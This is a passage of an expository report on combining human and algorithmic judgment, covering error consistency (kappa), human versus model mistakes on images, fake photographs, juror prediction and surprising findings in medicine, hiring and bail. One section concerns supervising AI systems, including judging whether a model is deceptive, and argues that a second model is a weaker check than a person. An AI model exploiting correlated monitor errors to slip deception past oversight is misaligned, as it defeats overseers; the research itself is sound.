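An obvious way to compare them is to count the cases on which both are right or both are wrong. But two accurate decision-makers will often be right together simply because each is usually right. Suppose one is right with probability *p*₁ and the other with probability *p*₂, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right with probability *p*₁*p*₂ and both wrong with probability (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂), so

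expected agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

With accuracies of 90% and 80%, that is 0.72 + 0.02, or 74%. Error consistency is the agreement beyond this level, as a share of the most there could be. Its usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the two decision-makers are both right or both wrong on 80% of cases, kappa is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. Out of 100 cases, they are both right on 75 and both wrong on 5, the more accurate one alone is right on 15, and the less accurate one alone is right on 5. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be wrong on only 2.

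A kappa of 0 means the mistakes overlap as much as chance would produce, and a negative value means they overlap less. A kappa of 1 means the two fail on the same cases, which is possible only if they are equally accurate. With accuracies of 90% and 80%, kappa cannot exceed 0.62, because in every hundred cases the weaker decision-maker must make at least ten mistakes that the stronger one does not. Kappa also ignores which wrong answer each one gives, so they count as agreeing if one calls a cat a dog and the other calls it a truck.

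Someone who guesses at random has a kappa of about 0 with everyone but is useless as a check on anyone, so a low kappa alone is not enough to recommend a reviewer.

### Image classifiers and people

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted this measure for machine vision from the social sciences and medicine, where researchers use kappa to measure how much people's ratings agree. In an earlier experiment, ten people had seen altered pictures for a fifth of a second each and sorted them into 16 categories, such as car, dog and chair. Some of the pictures were line drawings, and others combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Geirhos and colleagues gave the same pictures to 16 image-recognition networks.

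On the pictures with mixed shapes and textures, pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.331, while people and ResNet-50, one of the sixteen networks, had an average of 0.068. The networks' mistakes were far more alike. The two networks with the highest kappa, 0.793 on the line drawings, had different designs and very different numbers of layers.

Years of progress in accuracy had barely made the networks' mistakes more like people's on these two kinds of picture. AlexNet, from 2012, had a kappa of 0.080 with people, slightly above ResNet-50's. CORnet-S, which its designers modelled on the primate visual system, had a kappa of 0.066. On black silhouettes, however, the more accurate networks did make more human-like mistakes.

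These networks all learned from the same collection of labelled photographs, whereas current models learn from far more varied material. Studies from 2026 find more overlap between people and models than Geirhos and colleagues found on those two kinds of picture. But the newer studies use different tasks, so they cannot show whether models have become more like people.

### Fake evidence and AI supervision

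In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested whether people and models could recognise faked photographs of the kind that turn up in consumer and insurance disputes, such as pictures of a dented car or spoiled food. They collected 200 real photographs and used six image generators to imitate each one, producing 1,200 fakes. Each of 136 people without forensic training judged 20 images. Four models that accept both text and images (OpenAI's GPT-5.1, two versions of Google's Gemini 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL) judged all 1,400.

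The people were right 64.8% of the time, and rejected real photographs about as often as they accepted fakes. The models never mistook a real photograph for a fake, but missed between 42% and 68% of the fakes. Tan and colleagues then calculated how strongly each pair of judges correlated in which images they got right. (For two equally accurate judges, this correlation equals kappa.) The correlation was between 0.66 and 0.84 for pairs of models, and between 0.26 and 0.34 for people and a model.

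All four models missed 38.8% of the fakes. Tan and colleagues calculate that all four would have missed only 9.9% if their mistakes had been unrelated. That comparison makes the models look more alike than they are, because some generators produce fakes that nearly every model misses. If each model kept its actual detection rate for each generator and its mistakes were otherwise unrelated, all four would still miss about 29% of the fakes. This is still a problem for courts, because a person submitting a fake can choose the generator.

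People's and models' stated reasons help explain why they failed on different images. One fake showed burnt toast with fresh diced tomatoes. All four models classified it as real, and GPT-5.1's stated reason was the natural lighting and textures. A human participant rejected it because nobody would put burnt food on a plate with good tomatoes. But people also mistook creases in real receipts for signs of forgery and rejected 51.3% of the real receipts, while the best model correctly classified 90% of all the receipts and lists, real and fake.

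People and models were closer in accuracy in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which used 3,957 of the kind of questions that arise when people supervise AI systems, such as whether a model is being deceptive or a plan of action is unsafe. Three people answered each question without help, and their most common answer was right 62.5% of the time. Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, was right 65.3% of the time. The people alone were right on 12.7% of the questions, and Sonnet alone on 15.5%. Someone who always picked the right answer when either side had it would therefore score 78.0%.

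That is well above either score, but below the roughly 87% that a perfect chooser would have scored if the panels' mistakes had been unrelated to Sonnet's. Shi and colleagues also chose tasks that were hard for models. They excluded any task on which a model scored 70% or more in a trial run, because combining answers cannot add much when one side is nearly always right. So the study cannot show how often people would catch a model's mistakes in ordinary use.

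### When people add few correct answers

In jury selection, people added much less. For *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*, Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues (2026) had 410 mock jurors fill in a questionnaire about their background and attitudes and then decide a wrongful dismissal case. Three professional jury consultants used the questionnaires to predict which side each juror would favour. The researchers also trained two models on data from 273 of the jurors and tested them on the other 137. One was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The other was a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts that a juror will decide the way the most similar jurors in the training data did.

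The consultants' majority vote was right for 69.3% of the test jurors, the random forest for 81.8% and the nearest-neighbour model for 79.6%. The forest was right about 21 jurors the consultants got wrong, and the consultants were right about only 4 the forest got wrong. Knowing exactly when to believe the consultants would therefore raise the forest's accuracy by only about three percentage points. The nearest-neighbour model was right about 24 jurors the consultants got wrong, and wrong about 10 they got right.

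The study's design probably contributed to this result. The consultants had only the questionnaires, so they had no private information to contribute. At a real trial they would also hear jurors answer questions in person. The study also used a single invented case and a small test group, and four jurors are too few for a precise estimate. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a person's mistakes will differ usefully from a model's.

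The table shows these results alongside two earlier comparisons, one of COMPAS with lay people and one of an image classifier with a single person. The kappas are calculated from the published figures using the formula above, and the other columns are percentages of cases.

| | People right | Algorithm right | Only people right | Only algorithm right | Both wrong | Perfect chooser right | Kappa |
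|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI supervision, Sonnet (Shi and colleagues) | 62.5 | 65.3 | 12.7 | 15.5 | 22.0 | 78.0 | 0.39 |
| Jurors, random forest (Murthy and colleagues) | 69.3 | 81.8 | 2.9 | 15.3 | 15.3 | 84.7 | 0.52 |
| Jurors, nearest-neighbour model (Murthy and colleagues) | 69.3 | 79.6 | 7.3 | 17.5 | 13.1 | 86.9 | 0.36 |
| Reoffending, COMPAS (*Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*) | 64.9 | 65.2 | 15.9 | 16.2 | 18.9 | 81.1 | 0.29 |
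| Small photographs, one classifier and one person (Liu and colleagues) | 81.9 | 85.0 | 10.9 | 13.9 | 4.2 | 95.8 | 0.11 |

### Why the perfect chooser is only a ceiling

The figure is an upper limit on what a combination that picks one of the two answers could achieve. No real court or hospital has a perfect chooser, someone who can tell which answer is right whenever the person and the algorithm disagree.

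Some of the distance to the ceiling is also luck. Two people who answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins are each right half the time. A perfect chooser between their answers would be right 75% of the time, but their disagreements contain no information that a real chooser could use.

A real chooser needs some sign, visible before the outcome is known, that separates the cases where the person is right from those where the algorithm is. The researchers looked for such a sign for COMPAS and the lay people but found no useful one. The defendants about whom only the people were right were similar in age and number of previous offences to those about whom only COMPAS was right. On the defendants where the two disagreed, the best combined model reached an AUC of 0.60. A model that used the people's predictions and the defendants' records without the COMPAS scores reached 0.59, a difference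 well within the margin of error. The people saw only a few facts about each defendant, so the experiment does not show whether a judge's private information would help a chooser more.

Shi and colleagues tested rules for choosing between human and model answers across 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and human-model pairings. For each combination, they counted only the rule that did best on the test questions, which makes the rules look better than they are. Even so, the rules were on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better of the two sources alone. Such a rule had little room for error, because when exactly one of Sonnet and the human panel was right, it had to pick the right one 55% of the time just to match Sonnet.

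Confidence, the most natural sign of which side to trust, was too weak to rely on. Given one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, its stated confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time. For the human raters, agreement was higher for the right answer 64% of the time. In the experiment on fake evidence, the models' confidence was misleading. GPT-5.1 was right on 65% of the images where it rated its confidence 5 out of 7, but on only 29% where it rated it 7. A rule that trusted the more confident side would often have kept the model's least accurate answers.

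A simple rule can work when an algorithm's confidence indicates how likely it is to be right. Liu and colleagues replaced an image classifier's answer with a person's whenever the classifier's confidence was low. This raised accuracy from 85.0% to about 90%, nearly halfway to the ceiling of 95.8%. The rule worked because low confidence was a good sign that the classifier was wrong, while the person did almost as well on those pictures as on the rest. Neither condition is guaranteed for a bail decision, and a judge who can override an algorithm is choosing between its judgment and her own, so she has to recognise when hers is worse.

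### Why a second model may be a weaker check than a person

An organisation that does not trust one model may be tempted to have another model check it, which is cheaper than paying a person. How many mistakes the checker could correct depends on its error consistency with the first model as well as on its accuracy. If both have accuracy *p*, the checker will be right where the first model is wrong in a share of all cases equal to

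(1 − kappa) × *p* × (1 − *p*).

Suppose a model with 80% accuracy decides 1,000 cases and gets 200 wrong. Three checkers are also 80% accurate, so they would score the same on an accuracy test. The first, whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's, gets 160 of those 200 cases right. The second, whose mistakes overlap with the model's at a kappa of 0.3, gets 112 right, and the third, at a kappa of 0.6, gets 64 right.

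On the questions Shi and colleagues held back for testing, mistakes were less correlated between people and a model (0.41) than between two models, Sonnet and Google's Gemini (0.60). Someone who always picked the correct answer when either source gave it would have been right on 78.1% to 79.1% of the questions with a person and a model, but on only 74.9% with the two models. Sonnet and Gemini's mistakes overlapped even though the models come from different companies.

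In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a person was a better partner for a classifier than a second, more accurate classifier was. Pairing the first classifier, which was 85.0% accurate, with a person who was 81.9% accurate gave a highest possible accuracy of 95.8%. Pairing it with a classifier that was 90.0% accurate gave only 92.3%, because the two classifiers tended to agree (kappa of about 0.56). With a realistic rule that deferred to the partner when confidence was low, the person added 5.1 percentage points and the best available second model added 2.4. Specialised software may not help either. The best of three programs that Tan and colleagues tried for detecting generated images caught 9.2% of the fakes.

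Despite these results, a second model that is much more accurate than the available people may correct more mistakes than they would, as either model would have done in the jury consultants' case.

The human advantage is also easy to lose when people see the model's answer, and researchers usually measure it with people who have not. Shi and colleagues compared unaided people with others who saw three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short justification. On the questions Sonnet got wrong on its own, unaided panels were right 36.7% of the time and panels with the suggestions 20.6%. The panels with suggestions did better on the questions Sonnet got right, so overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. The researchers could not establish that they had assigned people to the conditions at random, so some of the fall on the questions Sonnet got wrong may reflect differences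 between the groups.

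## When is an unexpected machine finding accurate, and when can it be acted on?

An expert may find an algorithm's recommendation strange because the algorithm is wrong, or because it uses an accurate link the expert did not expect, meaning a connection between inputs and an outcome that holds on new data. Overriding a recommendation based on such a link can turn a good decision into a bad one. But some accurate links are dangerous to act on, and other surprising recommendations come from links that fail as soon as the data change. The person reviewing a case may be unable to tell which kind of link produced the recommendation.

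### Pain that the standard X-ray grade missed

Doctors use X-rays to grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis, a painful joint disease, from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. In the United States, Black patients report much more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. Many researchers concluded that the extra pain came from outside the knee, such as from stress. But the scale's developers worked with white British patients decades ago, so it might also miss physical damage. The cause of the pain affects treatment, because surgery and physical therapy can only help with causes inside the knee.

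Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from their knee X-rays alone. They trained it on 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 others. On a 100-point scale, Black patients' average pain was 10.6 points worse than that of other patients. Among patients with the same Kellgren–Lawrence grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9% of it. Among patients with the same network score, the gap was 6.1 points, a reduction of 43%. Much of the unexplained pain therefore seems to have had a cause visible in the knee that the grade did not measure.

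The network also predicted pain better than the grade did among patients of the same race, so it was doing more than working out a patient's race from the image and predicting more pain for Black patients. The researchers then trained it on four of the study's five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. It beat the grade every time, and on average it accounted for 31% of the racial gap at the site left out of training, compared with 7% for the grade. Patients with worse scores were also more likely to be in severe pain at later visits, even after the researchers adjusted for initial pain.

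The choice of outcome made the finding possible, because a network trained to reproduce radiologists' grades would have missed whatever the grades missed. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* (2024) uses the study to argue that developers should, where they can, train medical models on outcomes such as death or reported pain instead of clinicians' assessments. The paper overstates the result when it claims that the network eliminated racial disparities in X-ray assessment, since more than half of the racial gap in pain remained unexplained.

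The racial mix of the training data also mattered. Networks trained on a diverse set of patients reduced the unexplained racial gap 4.9 times as much as the grade did, on average, compared with 2.3 times as much for a network trained on the same number of patients, none of them Black.

How doctors should use the score is less clear. If surgeons used it in place of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for joint replacement would rise from 11% to 22%. But the researchers did not follow what happened to patients whose doctors used the score, and they call their analysis of surgery speculative. The score explains only 16% of the variation in pain (the grade explains 10%), and the researchers could not tell which features of the knee it relies on. For now, a high score is a good reason to look again at a patient whose pain seems out of proportion to the X-ray grade,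 but it is not enough to justify an operation.

### Job applicants whom recruiters would have rejected

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes a field experiment in which a large company acted on an algorithm's surprising choices of applicants for software engineering jobs. The company had trained the algorithm on several years of résumés to predict which applicants would receive a job offer. The algorithm gave roughly 800 of about 40,000 new applicants at least a 10% chance of an offer. Half of these, chosen at random, automatically got an interview, while the rest went through the usual human screening. The interviewers did not know about the experiment.

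The human screeners would have rejected about 30% of the algorithm's choices, mostly for lack of qualifications. The company interviewed these applicants anyway, and 37% passed. Cowgill reports that they were 14% more likely to pass than applicants whom both the algorithm and the screeners had chosen. They were also more likely to accept an offer, and those who joined added and deleted more lines of code per day. Many had unconventional backgrounds, such as a degree from a non-elite college, no previous experience or no referral from an employee.

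The algorithm was trained on the company's own decisions, yet it found people the company tended to reject. Cowgill attributes this to inconsistency among the screeners. Imagine 100 pairs of applicants. In each pair, one applicant went to a famous college and has a 20% chance of passing an interview, while the other went to an unknown college and has a 60% chance. Suppose the screeners interview one applicant from each pair, choosing the famous college in 70 pairs and the unknown one in 30. The records will then show 14 offers to the 100 applicants from famous colleges (20% of 70) and 18 to the 100 from unknown ones (60% of 30). An algorithm trained on these records will favour the unknown colleges, even though the screeners did the opposite.

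If the screeners had interviewed the unknown-college applicant in only 20 pairs, the records would show 12 offers against 16, and the algorithm would have learned their prejudice. Noise can therefore provide the evidence needed to correct a bias, even though it makes individual decisions worse. A consistently prejudiced employer has no such evidence because of selective labels.

The experiment is strong evidence about the company's interviews, because a random subset of the algorithm's choices skipped the human screening. It is weaker evidence about who makes a good engineer, because the interviewers were employees with their own preferences and lines of code are a crude measure of work. The 2020 draft is unfinished. Some comparisons have blanks in place of numbers, and the section meant to show which applicants benefited is empty, so the claim about unconventional applicants rests on the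 summary. Cowgill's (2023) CV still listed it as a working paper.

Not all résumé-screening algorithms widen the pool. At another large American firm, a conventionally trained algorithm raised the share of interviewees who were hired but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the firm's own process did.

### Why asthma seemed to protect against pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, an American research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model, which produced readable rules, included a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This made no medical sense, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

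But the rule described the records correctly. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

Some invented numbers show why acting on the rule would have been a disaster. Suppose that 5 of every 100 asthmatic patients die with intensive care, and that 25 would die if the hospital sent them home. Of every 100 other patients, 10 die with ordinary care. A model trained on these records will estimate a risk of 5% for asthmatics and 10% for everyone else, and both estimates will be right as long as the hospital keeps treating people as before. If the hospital uses the estimates to decide whom to send home, it will choose the asthmatics first, and 20 more of every 100 will die. The model has estimated

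P(death | asthma, the care asthmatics have been getting),

whereas the hospital needed to know

P(death | asthma, sent home).

The model made no statistical mistake that a larger sample would have corrected. Other hospitals also treat asthmatics urgently, so the link would probably have held there too. It would have disappeared only after hospitals began sending asthmatics home, and by then patients would have died.

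The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The networks had presumably learned the asthma link too, and the researchers knew ways of removing it. But they decided against using the networks on patients because nobody could see what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received intensive treatment, a network might have recommended sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression, where they could find the number attached to asthma and change it.

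This caution was justified. When Caruana and colleagues later applied a newer, readable type of model to 14,199 of the project's patients, asthma again appeared to lower the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspected that patients with lung disease or chest pain had also received earlier or more intensive care, and they proposed removing or editing those two links if further investigation confirmed it. The readable model had an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than a random forest's 0.846, so the researchers lost no accuracy on these patients by using a model they could inspect.

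Whether the asthma link is dangerous depends on what the model is used for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unedited model would suit a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they normally receive, and it does not use the forecast to decide who gets intensive care.

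The cause of the link also matters, and there may be more than one. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma often seek care sooner. If that were the only cause, asthmatics really would be in less danger when they reached the hospital, and some could perhaps go home safely. A record of who had asthma and who died cannot separate the benefit of arriving early from the benefit of intensive care.

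### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

Other surprising outputs depend on a link that exists only in the data the developers collected. Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding Variables Can Degrade Generalization Performance of Radiological Deep Learning Models*, trained a neural network to detect pneumonia using chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two institutions but 0.815 on X-rays from a third, Indiana University.

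In the training data, about 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Anyone who knew which hospital an X-ray came from would therefore know a lot about the chance of pneumonia without looking at the lungs. Ranking the patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network could also identify the hospital from the image almost perfectly, using cues such as the small metal markers that technicians place beside the patient.

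This was a shortcut feature, like the grass that leads an image classifier to call a cat a dog. It did not help in Indiana, where the two training hospitals' markers and equipment were no guide to who had pneumonia. It would not have helped within Mount Sinai either, because a cue that appears on every patient's X-ray cannot separate the sick from the healthy. The network had also learned something about pneumonia, since 0.815 is far better than chance. But a radiologist who saw a high score on a normal-looking X-ray could not have told whether the score came from the lungs or from the marker.

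### Faces that predict the judge

A link can also accurately describe something other than what it appears to. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, trained a network to predict from a defendant's police photograph alone whether a judge would order detention before trial. Detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the top and bottom quarters of its predictions, but by only 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes.

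The network predicted the judges' decisions, not the defendants' behaviour, so the finding does not show that dangerous people have a certain kind of face. Ludwig and Mullainathan explicitly reject that interpretation and tentatively attribute the pattern to mistakes by the judges. A risk score trained on the same decisions would recommend jail for people whose looks judges dislike. It would also do well when tested against the judges' later decisions, because those would reflect the same dislike.

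Known features of the photographs, including age, race, skin colour and how trustworthy a person looks, did not explain the network's success. To find out what did, the researchers digitally altered photographs to produce pairs of faces that differed as little as possible except in the predicted chance of detention. People recruited online guessed which face in each pair the network rated more likely to be detained, then learned whether they were right. With practice their accuracy rose to nearly 70%. When asked to describe the difference, many independently said that one face looked better groomed. A separate group then rated real photographs for grooming, and their ratings matched the network's predictions. The researchers repeated the procedure with grooming held constant, and participants named a second feature, a wider or heavier face.

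Judges were more likely to release defendants who were well-groomed, and also those who were heavy-faced. The detention rate was 5.5 percentage points lower for the best-groomed quarter of defendants than for the least-groomed quarter, and 7 points lower for the most heavy-faced quarter than for the least. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known of either pattern.

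In a laboratory experiment, participants playing a judge were more likely to detain the same invented defendant when a computer had made the face less groomed or less heavy. The researchers do not claim to have shown that grooming causes real judges to release people, but the result makes a direct effect plausible enough to test in court. The link between grooming and release is therefore useful as a reason to examine the judges, but it gives a court no grounds for detaining an untidy defendant.

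### Testing an unexpected link

The five cases suggest four tests. The simplest is to try the model on data from another site. This test exposed the pneumonia detector's shortcut. The knee network passed a version of it, but all five of its sites belonged to one study, and Pierson and colleagues say that other populations are still needed. The new site also has to differ in whatever might be producing the link. If judges in a second court also disliked untidy defendants, data from that court would confirm the connection between faces and detention, but would not show that faces measure risk.

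The second test is whether the recorded outcome is independent of past decisions by the people the algorithm is supposed to improve on. A patient's report of pain does not depend on what a radiologist saw. A judge's detention order is itself a past decision, so a pattern that predicts it presumably reflects how judges decide, unless there is evidence otherwise. Even an objective outcome can depend on past decisions. For example, whether a pneumonia patient died depended partly on the hospital's earlier decision to provide intensive care.

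The third test is whether acting on the prediction would remove the reason the outcome in the records was good or bad. Someone has to work out what that reason was. Sending asthmatics home removes the treatment that kept them alive, but interviewing an applicant with an unusual résumé does not remove whatever makes that person a good engineer.

The most convincing test is to use the algorithm's recommendations in some randomly chosen cases and compare the results with the rest. Random assignment shows what happens when people act on a link, even if nobody understands it. Cowgill's experiment was easy to accept because the draw could give applicants an interview but never take one away. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, have since used a field experiment to study AI assessment of recorded job interviews. Such experiments are harder in medicine. Caruana and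 colleagues note that it is usually unethical to randomise patients' care just to collect better data, and no hospital would send home randomly chosen asthmatics who have pneumonia. Researchers can sometimes use accidental variation instead, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer did by comparing high-testing and low-testing hospital shifts.

The table applies the tests to the five cases.

| | Holds at a new site? | Outcome independent of past decisions? | Would acting on it leave the cause in place? | Randomised use? |
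|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee X-rays and pain | Yes, at five sites within one study | Yes, patients reported their own pain | Yes, but the benefit of surgery for these patients is untested | No |
| Unconventional résumés | Not known; one company and one job | Partly; the interviewers did not know who had chosen each applicant | Yes | Yes |
| Asthma and pneumonia deaths | Probably, wherever asthmatics get intensive care | No, treatment affected who died | No, if patients are sent home | No, and it would be unethical |
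| Hospital markers and pneumonia | No | Largely irrelevant, since the link fails elsewhere | There is no medical cause to act on | No |
| Faces and detention | Not known | No, the outcome is the judge's decision | Not as a measure of risk | Only a laboratory test of how people react to faces |

### What a reviewer can check in one case

A recruiter, doctor or judge reviewing a single recommendation can perform almost none of these tests. They have no second site or random draw, and they often don't learn the outcome until long after the decision. Even then, one outcome is weak evidence. Of the applicants whom only Cowgill's algorithm wanted, 63% failed the interview, so a recruiter who interviewed one of them would probably have seen a failure and might have concluded that the algorithm was wrong. The recruiter would need about 350 interviews to distinguish a pass rate of 37% from one of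 30% with the reliability researchers usually require.

A reviewer can partly perform the test about causes. A doctor who sees a low predicted risk for an asthmatic can ask whether the risk would still be low if the patient went home. Answering requires knowing how hospitals treat asthma, but not how the model works. The reviewer can also check that the inputs are correct and use the documentation to find out whether the model predicts an event (such as a missed court date) or somebody's earlier decision.

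Seeming to make sense is a poor test of whether a link is real, because people are good at inventing explanations. Ludwig and Mullainathan worried that they would read their own ideas into the altered faces, as people do with inkblots, so they had independent participants describe the faces. The lack of an explanation is also weak evidence that a link is false, since nobody knows what the knee network detects.

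Looking inside the model helps reviewers find suspicious links, as it did with asthma, but it can mislead them about who benefits. Cowgill points out that an algorithm may penalize inexperience and still help inexperienced applicants, because human screeners penalize it more.

A colleague's agreement is a weak check if the colleague has already seen the recommendation. The screeners in Cowgill's experiment agreed with 60% of the algorithm's choices when they judged applicants without knowing those choices, and with 85% when they knew them. Their ratings of applicants the algorithm had chosen partly predicted who would pass the interview, but added no information beyond the algorithm's score.

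The organisation using the algorithm therefore has to do most of the testing before a recommendation reaches a reviewer, because only the organisation can collect outcomes across many cases. A doctor who knows that a knee score stayed accurate at five sites but has not been tested as a guide to surgery can sensibly use it to order another examination. With only the score, the doctor would have to guess whether it reflects the knee or something irrelevant, such as a metal marker.

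## Do people reject correct outputs because they are unfamiliar?

People do reject correct advice because it clashes with what they have learned, as an experiment with a computer game shows. But unfamiliarity is only one of several reasons people reject an algorithm's output, and it can be a good one, since an output that looks odd to an experienced person may well be a mistake. A reviewer has to decide how much weight to give that oddness.

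### How much an odd output should worry a reviewer

Suppose an algorithm answers yes or no in 1,000 cases, and 100 of its answers look odd to a reviewer. Suppose also that 70 of the odd answers and 855 of the other 900 (95%) are right, which makes the algorithm 92.5% accurate overall. The reviewer has good reason to be suspicious, because an odd answer is six times as likely to be wrong as an ordinary one. But if she reverses all 100, she corrects 30 mistakes and creates 70 new ones, and accuracy falls to 88.5%.

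When there are only two possible answers, reversing every strange one improves accuracy only if more than half of the strange ones are wrong. Strange answers can be wrong more often than other answers and still be right most of the time. With more than two possible answers, the case for rejecting strange ones is weaker, because a doctor who rejects a strange diagnosis may still not know the right one.

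Whether to reverse unfamiliar answers also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If the 100 odd answers all recommend releasing a defendant, following them leads to 30 missed court dates, and reversing them leads to 70 needless detentions. A court that considers a missed date three times as bad as a needless detention should therefore reverse them all, even though it will make more mistakes.

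The best response to an odd answer is usually to check it again. If the reviewer checks all 100 and reverses 20 of the 30 wrong answers along with 10 of the 70 right ones, accuracy rises to 93.5%. To do that, she needs evidence beyond the oddness itself, such as a mistyped input or private information about the case. She also rarely knows what share of odd answers are right. That share will be low if most of them are category errors and higher if the algorithm has found links that are accurate but unexpected.

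### A kitchen without a chef

Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025), in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether people would follow correct advice that looked wrong. In their game, the player manages a virtual kitchen with a chef, a sous-chef and a server. To make each of four burgers, the workers must chop the meat, cook it and plate it, in that order. Players assign the jobs and try to finish in as few time steps as possible. They learn how long a worker takes to do a job only by assigning it.

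In the harder version of the game, the chef leaves after two rounds and the player manages four more without him. The server takes 12 steps to cook a burger, the sous-chef takes 8 and the chef takes 4, so in a fully staffed kitchen the server should never cook. Without the chef, the best possible time is 34 steps, and players can achieve it only if the server cooks two of the four burgers. Cooking is the bottleneck, and sharing it equally leaves the sous-chef free for other jobs.

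The researchers trained a model to play the game well by trial and error. They then used records of 172 earlier players to find the simple rule that would save the most time if people added it to how they already played. The result was "Server should cook twice." Given a list that included this tip, the earlier players also picked the advice they thought would help others most. Their favourite was "Server should cook once," with 28% of the votes, followed by "Server should never cook," with 24%. The best players had the same favourite as the rest.

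Another 1,011 people then played the game. The researchers randomly gave each of them the algorithm's tip, the human tip, a third tip or no tip, and did not say where the tips came from. Lee and Sinchaisri report in *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making* that 24% to 48% of players followed the correct tip, depending on the round, while 83% to 88% followed the wrong one. The share who followed the correct tip more than doubled over the four rounds.

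Even so, the players with the correct tip did best. They took 37.1 steps on average in the final round, and 19% of them achieved the best possible time, compared with less than 1% in every other group. Players without a tip needed four rounds to play as well as players with the correct tip did in their first.

The gap in compliance overstates how much people preferred the human advice. Bastani and colleagues counted players as complying if they did what the tip recommended, whether or not the tip was the reason. Players without a tip were about as likely to have the server cook once as players who received that advice, so the human tip mostly described what people were going to do anyway. The correct tip led nearly half of its recipients to do something that players without it seldom did.

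### Why players ignored the correct tip

The tip seemed wrong because players had learned in the first two rounds, with a full kitchen, that having the server cook was a mistake. That lesson was correct then but no longer applied once the chef left. The researchers also ran an easier version of the game, in which the chef never left, with 1,317 other people. When asked which tip would help most if the chef did leave, these players most often answered that the server shouldn't cook. Some players even objected to the human tip for the same reason. *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021), an earlier version of the study, quotes one who complained that the server "takes forever to cook."

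But players also rejected the tip after trying it. Lee and Sinchaisri analysed comments from the 247 people who had received it. In the first round without the chef, one player had the server cook twice and finished in 41 steps. This player went back to having the server cook once, finished each remaining round in 38 steps, and concluded that the tip was bad. Another ignored the tip for two rounds, taking 38 steps each time, then tried it and finished in 34 steps twice.

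Both players had followed the same correct tip, but it covered only part of the best plan. In that plan, for example, the server also chops once before cooking, and the sous-chef chops three of the burgers. If the rest of the plan is poor, having the server cook twice can take longer than ignoring the tip. The player who gave up had seen real but misleading evidence against it.

The third tip in the experiment, "Sous-chef should plate twice," was also part of the best plan, but players who received it did worse than players with no tip. The researchers suggest that players struggled to fit it into the rest of their work, since plating comes late in the game and the bottleneck was cooking. So advice can be correct but not worth following for someone who doesn't know what else to change.

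Ignoring the correct tip could also add as little as one step. Lee and Sinchaisri point out that a player could finish in 35 steps, rather than 34, with the server cooking once, and that this plan may be easier to find. The extra step did reduce players' pay, since the bonus for a round was $0.75 for finishing in exactly 34 steps and $0.35 for 35 or 36.

Lee and Sinchaisri then ran the harder game with 60 new players, all of whom received the correct tip. Afterwards, 65% agreed that they had at some point not adopted the tip because it was counter-intuitive, and 57% agreed that they had not adopted it because of bad results. Players who reported these barriers were less likely to intend to follow the tip in the later rounds, but not clearly so in the first round without the chef. The strongest correlation, −0.46, was between reporting bad results as a barrier and intending to follow the tip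 in the third of the four rounds. The evidence is weak because the study had few players and tested many correlations, but it suggests that counter-intuitive advice puts people off more once they have also had bad results with it.

About 18 of the 60 players initially thought the tip was probably flawed and did not intend to follow it, but nearly half of this group later agreed that it had drawn their attention to ideas they would not otherwise have had.

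If unfamiliarity were the only obstacle, getting people to follow the tip should have improved their results. Bastani and colleagues tested this with 1,496 more players, all of whom received the correct tip. In the first two rounds without the chef, they paid some players to follow it, told others that high-performing players had followed it, and did both for a third group. A fourth group received easier advice first, to get them used to the idea, and a fifth received only the tip.

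Payment raised compliance in the final round by 18%, even though payments had stopped two rounds earlier. However, it saved only 0.4 steps. Combining payment with the information about other players raised compliance by 13% and barely changed the time taken. Easing people into the tip did not meaningfully raise compliance, and players' comments suggest the intermediate advice may have confused them.

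These results from the kitchen game may not apply directly to other settings. A player who follows a strategy tip still has to work out the rest of the plan, whereas a judge who accepts a recommendation to release a defendant has little left to work out. On the other hand, players saw how long they had taken after every round and could change their minds about the tip. Judges get much less feedback, so their first impression of an odd recommendation may last longer.

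### Machines that make unfamiliar mistakes

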